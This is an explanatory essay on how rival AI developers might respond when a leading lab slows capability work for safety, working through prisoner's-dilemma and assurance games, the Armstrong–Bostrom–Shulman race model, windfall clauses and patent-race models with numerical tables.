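# How rival AI developers respond when a leading developer slows capability work for safety

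## The question and the four possible responses

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They compete for customers, investors, researchers and computing power, and several of their chief executives also warn that the technology may become dangerous faster than anyone learns to control it. In September 2026 one of them, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, called for *pacing*, which means letting AI capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* points out that he was not asking for a moratorium. The usual objection is that rivals could overtake a company that slows down. The strength of this objection depends on how rivals respond.

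Suppose developer A has the strongest AI systems and developer B would need six months to match them. A's engineers find something worrying in testing, so for four months the company moves half its computing power and many of its best researchers from building the next system to making the current one safe. B's managers learn of this from an announcement or from a researcher who has changed jobs, and must decide whether to speed up, slow down or keep to their plans. OpenAI put its rivals in roughly this position in the summer of 2026, when it found that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking and paused its biggest training run for a few weeks. In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) calls that decision both expensive and admirable.

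### Lead and catch-up time

The *leader* is the developer with the most capable systems at a given time. A *follower* is any developer behind the leader and able to catch up. The *lead* is the distance between them, in capability or in months. Months are easier to grasp, but the number depends on how the lead is measured. Epoch AI, a research institute, puts Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months, because Epoch dates models by public release and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months.

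*Catch-up time* is how long the leader could stop completely before a follower caught up. In the example it is six months, provided that B can keep up its pace without A's help. Followers get this help by training on the outputs of the leader's models (distillation), reusing methods the leader has already proved, and buying the same training data later at a lower price. ChinaTalk estimates that without it, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. When a leader stops, this help eventually runs out, so catch-up time can be longer than the lead.

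### What a slowdown consists of

A *safety slowdown* is a deliberate cut in the pace of capability work to reduce risk. Companies slow down in different ways, and what rivals see and gain depends on the method.

A paused training run delays the leader's next system, though outsiders may not notice unless the company tells them. The follower gains time and is closer to the leader in real capability when the pause ends.

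A delayed release is much easier to see, since customers and competitors notice when an expected product fails to appear. Here the follower's gain is commercial. Rodriguez argues that for every week a company holds back, its rivals can win over customers, investors and the best researchers. But the leader's capabilities may keep growing in private, so ChinaTalk does not count a release delay as pacing at all. The follower also loses a model to learn from. If learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American developers hold their models for six months longer, the gap between them may hardly change.

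Moving staff and computing from capability work to safety is the hardest kind of slowdown to observe, and its effect on the leader's progress is also hard to estimate. Each step up in capability multiplies the computing required, so a leader that diverts a large share of its machines loses less ground than that share suggests. Some of the resulting safety work may also reach the follower. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* includes a model in which each developer's safety equals its own investment plus a fraction of its rival's.

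### Four responses

B can speed up by buying more computing power, shortening its tests or bringing a release forward while A is occupied. The extreme case is *racing*, or developing as fast as possible whatever the risk.

B can also *match*, which means slowing down because A did. If B slows because it lacks chips, or because its own tests found a fault, that does not count as matching.

B can carry on unchanged, with the budget, the training schedule and the release dates that it had already planned.

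Finally, B can act on what it learns about A's lead. A company that stops for four months presumably expects nobody to pass it in that time. If B's managers had thought themselves two months behind, they now have reason to think the gap is larger. They might conclude that the race is lost and that taking risks to win it makes no sense, or they might put everything into closing the gap. They may also wonder what A's engineers found, and whether B's own systems pose the same danger. From outside, this response can look like speeding up, matching or carrying on, because it differs only in B's reasons.

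Observers easily mistake a rival's unchanged course for acceleration, because the gap closes in either case. During its four-month slowdown, A works at half speed and makes two months' worth of its normal progress. B keeps to its plan and makes four, so A's lead falls from six months to four. B may well launch a strong model during the slowdown, and the press will report that B seized its chance, although B has not reacted to anything. If B had raised its pace by half, it would have made six months' worth of progress and cut the lead to two months. Only that further loss of two months would come from a decision by B. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what B would have done if A had kept going. Release dates are a poor guide to that, since work on a model starts long before its launch.

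The same confusion can arise in theory. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a mathematical study of pacing, describes a pattern in which the firm behind always races, while the firm ahead races up to a chosen distance beyond what safety work can support and then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. The follower races throughout the leader's pause, but it was already racing before the pause began. An observer could also make the reverse mistake and see matching when a follower's effort has stayed constant, because the follower may progress more slowly once the leader stops releasing models to learn from.

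If followers carry on unchanged, the leader can work out beforehand how much of its lead a slowdown will use up. If they speed up, the loss depends on how much spare money, computing power and staff they can bring in, which the leader may not know.

### Two games

Game theory can help analyze which response serves a follower best. A *best response* is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice.

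AI Impacts uses a simple game whose rules can also apply to a leader and a follower. Each player either slows or races, and a player that races loses one unit. If either races, there is some chance of a disaster, in which both players lose ten units. If no disaster happens, a lone racer takes ten units from the player that slowed, but if both race, neither takes anything. In the first case, the chance of disaster is 10%. The follower's payoff comes first in each cell.

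| Disaster chance 10% | Leader slows | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower slows** | 0, 0 | −10, 7 |
| **Follower races** | 7, −10 | −2, −2 |

The payoff of 7 is the expected value of a 90% chance of gaining ten and a 10% chance of losing ten, minus one unit for racing. The follower does better by racing whether the leader slows (7 against 0) or races (−2 against −10). The same is true for the leader, so the only equilibrium is that both race and each gets −2, although both would prefer the 0 they would get by slowing together. This is the *prisoner's dilemma*.

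Now raise the chance of disaster to 50%, the figure in AI Impacts' own version, and leave every other rule alone.

| Disaster chance 50% | Leader slows | Leader races |
|---|---|---|
| **Follower slows** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **Follower races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If the leader races, the follower should still race (−6 against −10). But if the leader slows, the follower now does better by slowing too (0 against −1). Both slowing is an equilibrium, and so is both racing. This is an *assurance game*, or *stag hunt*, in which the follower's choice depends on how far it trusts the leader to slow. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) says a company should cooperate when its expected payoff from cooperating, given the probability that the other side cooperates, exceeds its expected payoff from defecting. In the table above, that probability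 has to be more than 80%. A fairly modest doubt about whether the leader's slowdown is real, or will last, is therefore enough to make the follower race, even though it would do better by matching a real slowdown.

In the assurance game, a leader that visibly slows first can expect the follower to slow too. In the prisoner's dilemma, it can expect the follower to race, which would leave the leader with a payoff of −10, so it has no reason to slow first.

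Under these rules, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of disaster is below 45% and an assurance game when it is between 45% and 90%. Above 90%, neither side gains by racing, whatever the other does. The exact thresholds mean little because AI Impacts made up the stakes, as it acknowledges. But two people who agree on every rule of the game can still predict opposite behaviour from the follower if they disagree about the chance of disaster.

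### Which table applies

Much public discussion assumes the first table, the prisoner's dilemma. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition acknowledging that no company could risk slowing alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the companies' situation in the same way. The Estonian technology commentator Kristjan Port agrees, arguing in Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) that a market leader would risk slowing only if it could restrain its competitors with an even more powerful model.

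Critics of that reading dispute the payoffs. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online post by a philosophy teacher, makes the sharpest version of this argument. Let W be the value of winning and D the size of the loss in a disaster, both measured against a world in which nobody builds the technology. Racing against a rival that holds back is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster is below W/(W + D). If disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. If disaster is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%, and Amodei and Elon Musk have both estimated the chance of disaster at 10% or more. A commenter objected that an executive who expects advanced AI to cure ageing may see speed as the difference between dying and living more or less for ever, which makes W very large for him personally. The teacher conceded that company heads might well reason that way.

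*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar dividing line for two countries racing to build AI that can replace human thought in most tasks. In its model, A is the payoff of arriving first, B is the payoff of arriving second, c is the harm both countries suffer if either accelerates, and x is the chance, below one half, that a cautious country still arrives first against one that accelerates. Mutual caution is an equilibrium when (0.5 − x)(A − B), the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival before subtracting the harm, is less than c. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.2, that gain is 2.4, so mutual caution is stable if the shared harm is above 2.4, and the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if it is below. Against a rival that is already accelerating, caution is never the better choice in this model, because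 the harm occurs either way.

The formula's result also depends heavily on the prize for being first. Askell and colleagues point out that late entrants to a market often do better because they can copy the front-runner's research. Abraham and colleagues list a second-mover advantage among the factors that would change their result.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is another attempt to escape the prisoner's dilemma. It starts with standard payoffs for each side: 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 0 for being left behind and 2 for a mutual race. It then lowers the payoff for a mutual race to 1 because of catastrophic risk, and the payoff for racing alone to 3 because a lead may not bring domination. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is only narrowly true, because racing now does as well as restraint against a rival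 that holds back and still does better against one that races, so a follower with any doubt about the leader would race. The paper's case rests more heavily on the claim that a side which refrains makes its opponent substantially less likely to race, but a payoff table cannot establish this because it is a claim about how rivals behave.

Some followers may see no dilemma because they prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe developers earn 2 each per round and two safe ones earn 1 each, so both do better by racing if the accumulating risk is ignored. Over a whole race, the safe pair can expect 59 each, and the unsafe pair can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of escaping ruin. Restraint is therefore better for both only if the chance of ruin exceeds about 13%. A follower that estimates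 a lower chance would decline a joint slowdown even if it fully trusted the leader.

A follower's response therefore depends on the payoffs its own managers believe in, which may differ from those the leader believes in. A leader usually slows because it has come to think the danger is high. If the follower still thinks the danger is low, the leader is playing an assurance game while the follower is playing a prisoner's dilemma, and the follower races. Askell and colleagues similarly warn that companies with different perceptions of risk will find it harder to cooperate.

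Developers also make this choice more than once. Repeated play can sustain restraint because each developer can respond to a rival that speeds up by speeding up too. This threat works only if the rival's cheating is detected. Abraham and colleagues add that the game may end abruptly, since there is no later round in which to punish the first side to build the decisive system.

A formal model can show which response follows from given payoffs, but not whether any developer has those payoffs. Simulations use estimates of computing, staff and research speed instead of invented numbers, and any errors in those estimates carry over into the results. Experiments have real people make the choice, though for small sums and under rules they have only just learned. Language models can take their place, but according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) they follow more extreme policies than people do.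 Historical cases of restraint between states involved real stakes but a different technology. Public commitments are evidence of what a company wants others to expect of it. Its later conduct is the most direct evidence, but nobody can observe what the company would have done if the leader had not slowed.

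## A one-shot race model: how the lead and enmity decide the response

The two-by-two games leave out the size of the lead, so a follower one week behind faces the same payoffs as one two years behind. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which the lead matters and each developer chooses how many precautions to take, instead of simply slowing or racing. Several later models of AI races start from this one. The 2013 model shows how far a leader can slow down before the follower decides to pass it.

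### The rules

Several developers compete to build the first transformative AI system. Each has a capability, c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each developer then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a developer down, so its score is c − s, and the developer with the highest score builds the system first. The system works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that ruins everyone.

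A developer's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 a developer doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

A developer gives up one unit of capability by moving from no precautions to complete safety. If complete safety would take ten months, a lead of 0.2 is two months and a safety level of 0.4 is four months of precautions. The model doesn't include calendar time, but months make its results easier to follow. In the model, a leader slows down for safety by raising its safety level, s.

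### When the follower overtakes

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability. The leader is ahead by Δ and has chosen safety s. To finish first, the follower needs the higher score, so its own safety must be below s − Δ. If it goes just below that level, it wins and can expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's system is safe multiplied by the value of a rival's victory. The follower therefore overtakes only if

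s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can raise its safety as far as Δ/e, its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, and keep its place. If Δ/e is 1 or more, it can be completely safe.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the leader's safety is Δ/e when that is below 1, and 1 otherwise. Their reason is also that, at this level, the second developer's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk it would have to run. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) reach the same value by another route in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their model, luck also affects who wins, and as the effect of luck shrinks towards zero, the leader's safety converges on Δ/e and the follower's on (1 − e)Δ/e.

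With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the limit is 0.4. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower could win by dropping to 0.2, which is worth 0.2 to it. Staying behind is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader chooses 0.6, the follower can win at 0.4. Winning is then worth 0.4 and staying behind 0.3, so the follower overtakes.

With enmity of 0.2, even a completely safe leader stays ahead, because overtaking and staying behind are both worth 0.8 to the follower. With enmity of 1, staying behind is worth nothing, so the follower overtakes whenever it can win while taking any precautions at all. The leader then stays ahead only if its safety level is no higher than 0.2.

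| Enmity (lead of 0.2) | Highest safety the leader can hold | Months of precautions | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 4 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 2 | 80% |

In this model, a leader can slow down for longer than its lead lasts without being overtaken, unless enmity is 1. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a two-month lead can spend four months on precautions, because the follower would have to cut its own precautions below two months to overtake it, and would rather lose than do that.

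The follower still makes the leader give up much of its safety. If both start out completely safe, the follower can drop to just under 0.8 and take first place. The leader then trims its precautions slightly and retakes first place, the follower trims again, and so on until the leader is at 0.4 and the follower at 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that developers could reach the equilibrium through small steps like these. At the end the leader is still in front, so an observer would see no overtaking, but the leader's precautions have shrunk from ten months to four. In equilibrium, then, the follower's response shows up mainly in how little the leader slows.

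### What enmity measures

Enmity, e, compares two losses: how much worse a rival's safe victory is than one's own, and how much worse a disaster is than one's own victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that e can be high because two sides are old enemies, or simply because losing would be very damaging. In their example, the American government set aside some of the concerns of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory, because it feared that Germany would build the atomic bomb first. Presumably it would have accepted less risk if Britain had been the rival.

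Armstrong and colleagues give every developer the same enmity, but the e in the follower's rule measures the follower's own enmity. A leader's lack of enmity toward its rivals therefore doesn't help it if the follower dreads its victory. To know how far it can slow, the leader has to estimate how a competitor's managers would feel about losing, which may be harder than estimating its lead.

Because e is a ratio, it also falls when the follower comes to think a disaster would be worse. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint about two rival states, lets the cost of a disaster exceed the value of winning and presents this as a departure from the earlier model. The existing scale for e can already express this in the follower's rule. Let winning be worth 1, let W be the winner's advantage over the loser, and let C be the cost of a disaster. The follower's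 rule is then the same as before, with e = W/(1 + C). If the winner takes everything and a disaster costs nothing beyond the lost prize, e is 1. If a disaster costs four times what victory is worth, e is 0.2, and the leader in the example can be completely safe. A leader that convinces its follower of how bad a disaster would be can therefore slow further without lengthening its lead.

### What developers know, and how many there are

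So far everyone has known everyone's capability. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for two other conditions.

In one version of the model, no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own. "Racing to the Precipice" argued in 2013 that this was close to the real situation, since organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. Every developer then chooses the same safety level s, and each of the n developers has a 1/n chance of winning. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a developer's chance of winning by ε/µ, where µ is the range of possible capabilities, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e, where e is the level of enmity. The cut also loses the developer ε/n, because it might have won anyway and would now do so with a riskier system. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), and if that comes to more than 1, every developer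 is completely safe.

In the other case, each developer knows its own capability but not its rivals'. Safety then rises with capability, at c/(en − e + 1) up to a maximum of 1, so weaker developers take more risk. When developers also know their rivals' capabilities, even a strong one takes risks if the next is close behind.

The table shows the chance of disaster the model's formulas give at an enmity of 0.5, averaged over all the capabilities the developers might draw. The maximum capability µ measures how much capability matters relative to precautions. At µ = 5, the strongest possible developer is ahead of the weakest by five times as much as complete safety would set a developer back.

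| µ | Developers | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Risk falls as µ rises, because skimping on safety gains a team little when capability decides the race. When µ is close to 0, the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think policy can do little about µ, which depends mostly on the technology, though funders could favour research where haste brings little advantage.

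Their most surprising result is that ignorance is the safest condition. Private knowledge is at least as safe as public knowledge at an enmity of 1, but public knowledge can be safer when both enmity and µ are low, as in the table's first row. The order changes as µ grows because the danger shrinks faster under private knowledge. Public knowledge is dangerous when the top two developers are close together, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µ. Under private knowledge, the most capable developer always wins, so the winner gambles only if every developer is weak, and the chance of that shrinks in proportion to 1/µⁿ. The ranking also depends on luck playing no part in the race. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when a small advantage all but guarantees victory.

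These are averages, and the outcome of a particular race depends on the gap the developers discover. Two developers with an enmity of 0.5 will race completely safely if they learn they are 0.5 or more apart, because the leader can take every precaution and the follower won't try to pass. If they learn they are 0.05 apart, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.1. So a follower has less reason to speed up if it learns that the gap is bigger than it thought.

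Additional developers make the race more dangerous when nobody knows any capability and when everyone knows all of them. In the second case the leader has to worry only about the developer in second place, so a newcomer matters only if it takes that place and shortens the lead. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so going from two developers to five cuts it from a third of µ to a sixth. When capabilities are private and µ is high, however, five developers are slightly safer than two, as the last two rows of the table show. Only weak developers gamble in that condition, and the best of five is seldom weak. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most useful step would usually be to encourage groups to merge. Splitting them would help only in unusual cases, and someone would have to make sure that the separated teams didn't remember each other's capabilities. More recent work also tends to find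 that more rivals mean more haste. In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for example, fragmentation shifts an industry's resources towards speed (*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, 2026).

### Sharing the prize

If enmity decides how far a leader can slow, anything that makes losing less painful should let it slow further. One proposal that would do this is the *windfall clause*, a promise by AI developers to give a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 to spread the benefits of AI. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added it to the race model and found that it could also make the race safer.

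Their version adds two numbers. The first, τ, is the share of the prize that the winner donates. The second, *donation enmity* (d), measures how badly a developer rates a donation of the whole prize, from 0 (as good as keeping the money) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause reduces the value of winning to 1 − τd, but it also gives the loser part of the benefit, since the donations go to causes that the loser values too. In the follower's rule, enmity falls from e to e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

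In the earlier example, the leader has a lead of 0.2 and the follower has an enmity of 0.5. If both developers have pledged half the prize and d is 0.2, effective enmity falls to about 0.28, and the highest safety the leader can hold rises from 0.4 to 0.72. Winning is now worth a tenth less to the leader, but a safe victory is far more likely, so its expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65. The follower still loses, but its expected payoff rises from 0.2 to about 0.47. A pledge of about 65% would let the leader be completely safe and would also give it its highest expected payoff.

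A leader far enough ahead to be completely safe has no such reason to sign, because it would give away part of the prize without gaining any safety. The clause is most attractive to a leader with a close rival, which is also the leader least able to slow down on its own.

Bova and colleagues also ask whether developers would sign before they know who is ahead. With two developers, µ = 2 and an enmity of 0.5, both gain from pledging the entire prize if d is at most about 0.4. This limit rises as the race becomes more dangerous, whether through more competitors, higher enmity or a lower µ. Once capabilities are public, developers often have a stronger reason to sign than before. When enmity is high, the reason can be weaker than before, but in those cases it was very strong to begin with. Developers that signed early would therefore rarely want to leave.

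All of this assumes that the winner pays. The clause takes effect only if every competitor has signed, which removes the temptation to let others bear the cost. But a developer that has just built the most powerful technology in the world might be able to ignore a court, a problem O'Keefe and colleagues had already discussed. Bova and colleagues reply that developers gain so much from the clause that they have a strong incentive to find a way to make it binding. They may be right, but they don't say how developers would do it. If the follower doubts that the leader will pay, its enmity doesn't change, and the leader can't slow down any more than it could without the clause.

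### What the model leaves out

In this model, all developers choose their safety once, at the same time, so none sees another slow down. The follower's rule is its best response to the level of safety it expects, whereas real followers react to a pause they have heard about and may change their minds a month later. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* instead lets firms choose their speed at every date.

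The order of moves can greatly change the result. Suppose the lead is only 0.1 and the enmity is 0.5. When both developers choose at once, the leader can hold a safety of 0.2, which is also its expected payoff, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the leader could instead commit to complete safety before the follower chose, the follower would overtake with a safety of just under 0.9. The leader would lose the race, but its expected payoff would rise to about 0.45, and the chance of disaster would fall to about 10%. The commitment has to be binding, because once the follower had moved ahead, the leader would be tempted to reduce its safety slightly to retake first place, and both would start cutting safety again.

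The leader may also have fewer options for how much to slow than the model allows. In Roussel and colleagues' version, a state can only pause, which is completely safe, or race, which carries a 15% chance of disaster if it wins. Luck partly decides the winner. Suppose the lead is 0.2, the winner takes everything, and luck has the smaller of the two weights they examine. If the leader pauses and the follower races, the follower's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. By their formulas, both race if the loss from a disaster is less than about 1.4 times the value of victory, and both pause if it is more than about 3.6 times that value. In between, the leader pauses and the follower races, which they call Subversion. This never happens in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because the leader can give up just enough safety to stay ahead.

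In the original model, the developer with the higher score always wins, so even the smallest cut in precautions can decide the race. When chance plays a larger part, a cut improves a developer's odds less, and Emery-Xu and colleagues find that both sides usually take more care.

In the model, the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's precautions. In the first example, the follower ended with a safety of 0.2 and harmed nobody because it never finished its system. Real developers test and release systems throughout a race, and one in second place can cause an accident. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend the model so that the loser's precautions count for up to half of overall safety. Each developer then benefits less from its own precautions and takes fewer of them. When neither developer knows its own or its rival's capability and both sides' precautions count equally, safety falls by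 a quarter at an enmity of 0.5 and by half at an enmity of 1, unless it would have been complete anyway.

Finally, the race in the model ends when somebody wins. Askell and colleagues doubt that AI development has a finish line and think it may be a perpetual contest to stay ahead. They expect developers to keep hurrying in that case too, especially when the gap is small. But a follower that can come second this year and first the next has less to lose by staying behind, and the model leaves this out.

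## Number of rivals and size of the gap in other race models

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, extra developers usually make the race more dangerous, and each one brings its own talent and money. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead keeps the industry's total resources fixed and divides them among more firms.

### Splitting one pool among more developers

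In one economic model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows it down. Being first is enormously valuable, and a catastrophe harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race. As the number of firms grows, each puts a larger share of its resources into speed, according to a summary by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists who built the model work. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

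A small example with invented payoffs shows why. Each of N equally equipped developers puts a share v of its resources into speed and the rest into safety. Its chance of finishing first equals its share of the industry's total speed, and if it finishes first, its system causes a disaster with probability v. A safe win is worth 1, a rival's safe win 0 and a disaster −1, which amounts to an enmity of 0.5. The example ignores how soon AGI arrives, which the economists' model includes. In equilibrium, each developer chooses v = (N − 1)/(3N − 1).

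| Developers | Share put into speed (also the chance of disaster) | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 |
| 5 | 29% | −0.14 |
| 10 | 31% | −0.24 |

The pressure to cut precautions comes from the chance of winning that a developer can take from its rivals. If it raises its speed by 1%, its chance of finishing first rises by about 0.5% against one rival and 0.8% against four, because four rivals together start with a larger share of that chance. The expected harm from its thinner precautions doesn't grow to match, since they matter only if it wins.

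With more than three developers, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none gains by dropping out. In a race of five, a developer that dropped out would lose its chance of winning and still face a 27% risk of disaster from the other four, so its payoff would fall from −0.14 to −0.27. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar threshold, a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they make it safer only in markets below that size.

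The result agrees with the one-shot model when everyone knows all capabilities or nobody knows any. The two can differ when capabilities are private, because a newcomer in the one-shot model may be the strongest developer, whereas splitting a fixed pool among more developers only makes each one smaller.

According to the Harris School's summary, if a company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. The example supports this, but the effect is much smaller with five developers than with two. When one of two developers halves the share it puts into speed, from 20% to 10%, the other does best to cut its own from 20% to about 15.5%. When one of five halves its share, the other four cut theirs only from 28.6% to 27.5%, because each still has three rivals that have barely slowed.

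### When more rivals mean more care

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), an earlier paper by one of the three economists, reaches the opposite result on the number of rivals. It finds that developers are most reckless when there are two rivals and that additional rivals make everyone more careful.

In his model, every developer ends up with a product, and the least careful one determines the risk for all. A developer that loosens its restrictions beyond everyone else's raises the risk by the full amount, whether or not it wins. Its potential gain is proportional to (N − 1)/N², where N is the number of developers, so the gain shrinks as the field grows, from 0.25 for two developers to 0.22 for three and 0.16 for five. His formula implies that two rivals are worse than three only if the developer most eager to win values victory less than it fears disaster.

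The models therefore disagree about when cutting corners harms the developer that does it. Armstrong and colleagues, like the example above, count only the winner's precautions, so in a field of five a developer's haste harms it one time in five. In Polborn's model, haste harms the developer every time. Companies that release systems throughout the race seem closer to Polborn's model, though it seems unlikely that the least careful developer alone determines the danger.

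In Polborn's model, a leader that holds back alone loses ground without making anyone safer. All developers settle on the same level of caution, and the most reckless developer's preferences determine which levels can last. But several levels can be equilibria, and Polborn notes that only the best of these would survive if developers moved in turn. A leader that visibly went first could then bring its rivals to that level, but not to a more cautious one.

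*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* simulates an industry in which each developer keeps its own computing power as others join, and compares two assumptions about how hazard depends on the number of developers. In its starting scenario, three developers race, each using half its computing power for capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If the industry's total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of developers, two developers each use 11% of their computing power for capability research, with a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four use 95%, with an 81% chance. If each developer instead adds a fixed hazard of its own, competitive pressure peaks at three developers, and the share used for research can fall as more join. Total risk still rises in every case the paper calculates, because there are more developers that could cause an accident.

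The number of developers, N, also affects how rivals respond to a small slowdown in this model. Rivals slow down too if the prize for winning is more than N(N − 2) times the value a developer keeps whether or not it wins, and they speed up if it is less. That multiple is 0 for two developers, so a single rival always slows a little. It rises to 3 for three developers, 8 for four and 15 for five. When one developer slows, the others become more likely to win. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which favours caution, but in a large field they also gain more from speeding up further.

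Rivals respond more clearly to large slowdowns. When one of three developers cuts its research to almost nothing, the other two cut theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%. The risk of catastrophe falls to 57%. This drop is about a quarter of what it would be if all three cut their research to almost nothing.

### Why distant followers give up

Most of these models start with equal rivals, so they can't show how a follower's behavior changes with the gap. Economists studied this in the 1980s with models of *patent races*, in which firms compete to make an invention and only the first gets the patent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, draws on this literature, to which Fudenberg contributed.

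*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole, 1983) showed that even a small lead can end a race. If each firm can see the other's progress and luck plays no part, the leader can always match the follower's pace and finish first. The follower gives up rather than spend money on a race it is certain to lose, and the leader can then take its time. The race continues if the follower can leapfrog the leader, for instance through a discovery that puts it in front before the leader can react.

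Harris and Vickers, in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), studied races in which effort doesn't guarantee progress. In their model, the follower keeps trying, but less hard than the leader, and both try hardest when they are level.

An example with simple rules has the same features. The leader needs one more step to finish, and the follower needs one or more. In each round, both choose how much to spend, and one of them takes a step. Each side's chance of taking that step equals its share of the round's spending. The first to finish gets 100, and neither side gets its spending back. Working backwards from the finish gives the best amount for each side to spend at each distance.

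| Follower's position | Leader spends in the round | Follower spends in the round | Follower's chance of winning the race | Leader's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 1 step behind | 14 | 4.7 | 12.5% | 67 |
| 2 steps behind | 1.4 | 0.07 | 0.6% | 97 |
| 3 steps behind | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01% | 100 |

Suppose a leader two steps ahead stops to work on safety until the follower has gained a step. The follower, which had almost given up, now spends nearly 70 times as much, and its chance of winning rises from 0.6% to 12.5%. When the leader resumes, it has to respond by spending ten times as much per round as it did before the pause. Its expected profit has fallen from 97 to 67 although it is still ahead, and losing a second step would reduce that profit by another 42. For a leader three steps ahead, losing one step would reduce expected profit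 by only about 3.

A slowdown of the same length can harm the leader very little or a great deal, depending on how much of its lead remains afterwards. The follower's extra effort lasts as long as the gap stays small, even after the pause ends, so the leader could face a harder race after finishing its safety work than it did before the slowdown.

The example exaggerates the effect of the gap because it assumes that second place earns nothing. A follower that can earn good money from systems slightly behind the best never gives up entirely, so its effort should vary less with the gap. A pause by the leader would then increase the follower's effort by less, but the leader would also face steadier competition before any pause.

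### Followers that gamble

In a patent race, extra effort wastes money at worst, but a follower racing for a dangerous technology can also catch up by taking risks that fall on everyone. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft paper on rival states, models this choice. Each state's technical knowledge grows over time, partly by luck. In every period, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better.

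They compare the follower to a runner near the end of a race. Runners who are level have a fair chance without cheating, and those far behind accept defeat. A runner slightly behind knows that cutting a corner is the only way to win.

The one-shot model's payoffs allow a rough estimate of this. Suppose the leader's system is safe. If the follower cuts corners, there is a 50% chance of disaster. If no disaster happens, the follower wins 5% of the time from far behind, 50% from close behind and 90% when level. If it doesn't cut corners, it wins half the time when level and never when behind.

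| Follower's position | Careful, e = 0.5 | Cuts corners, e = 0.5 | Careful, e = 0.9 | Cuts corners, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far behind | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Close behind | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Level | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.46 |

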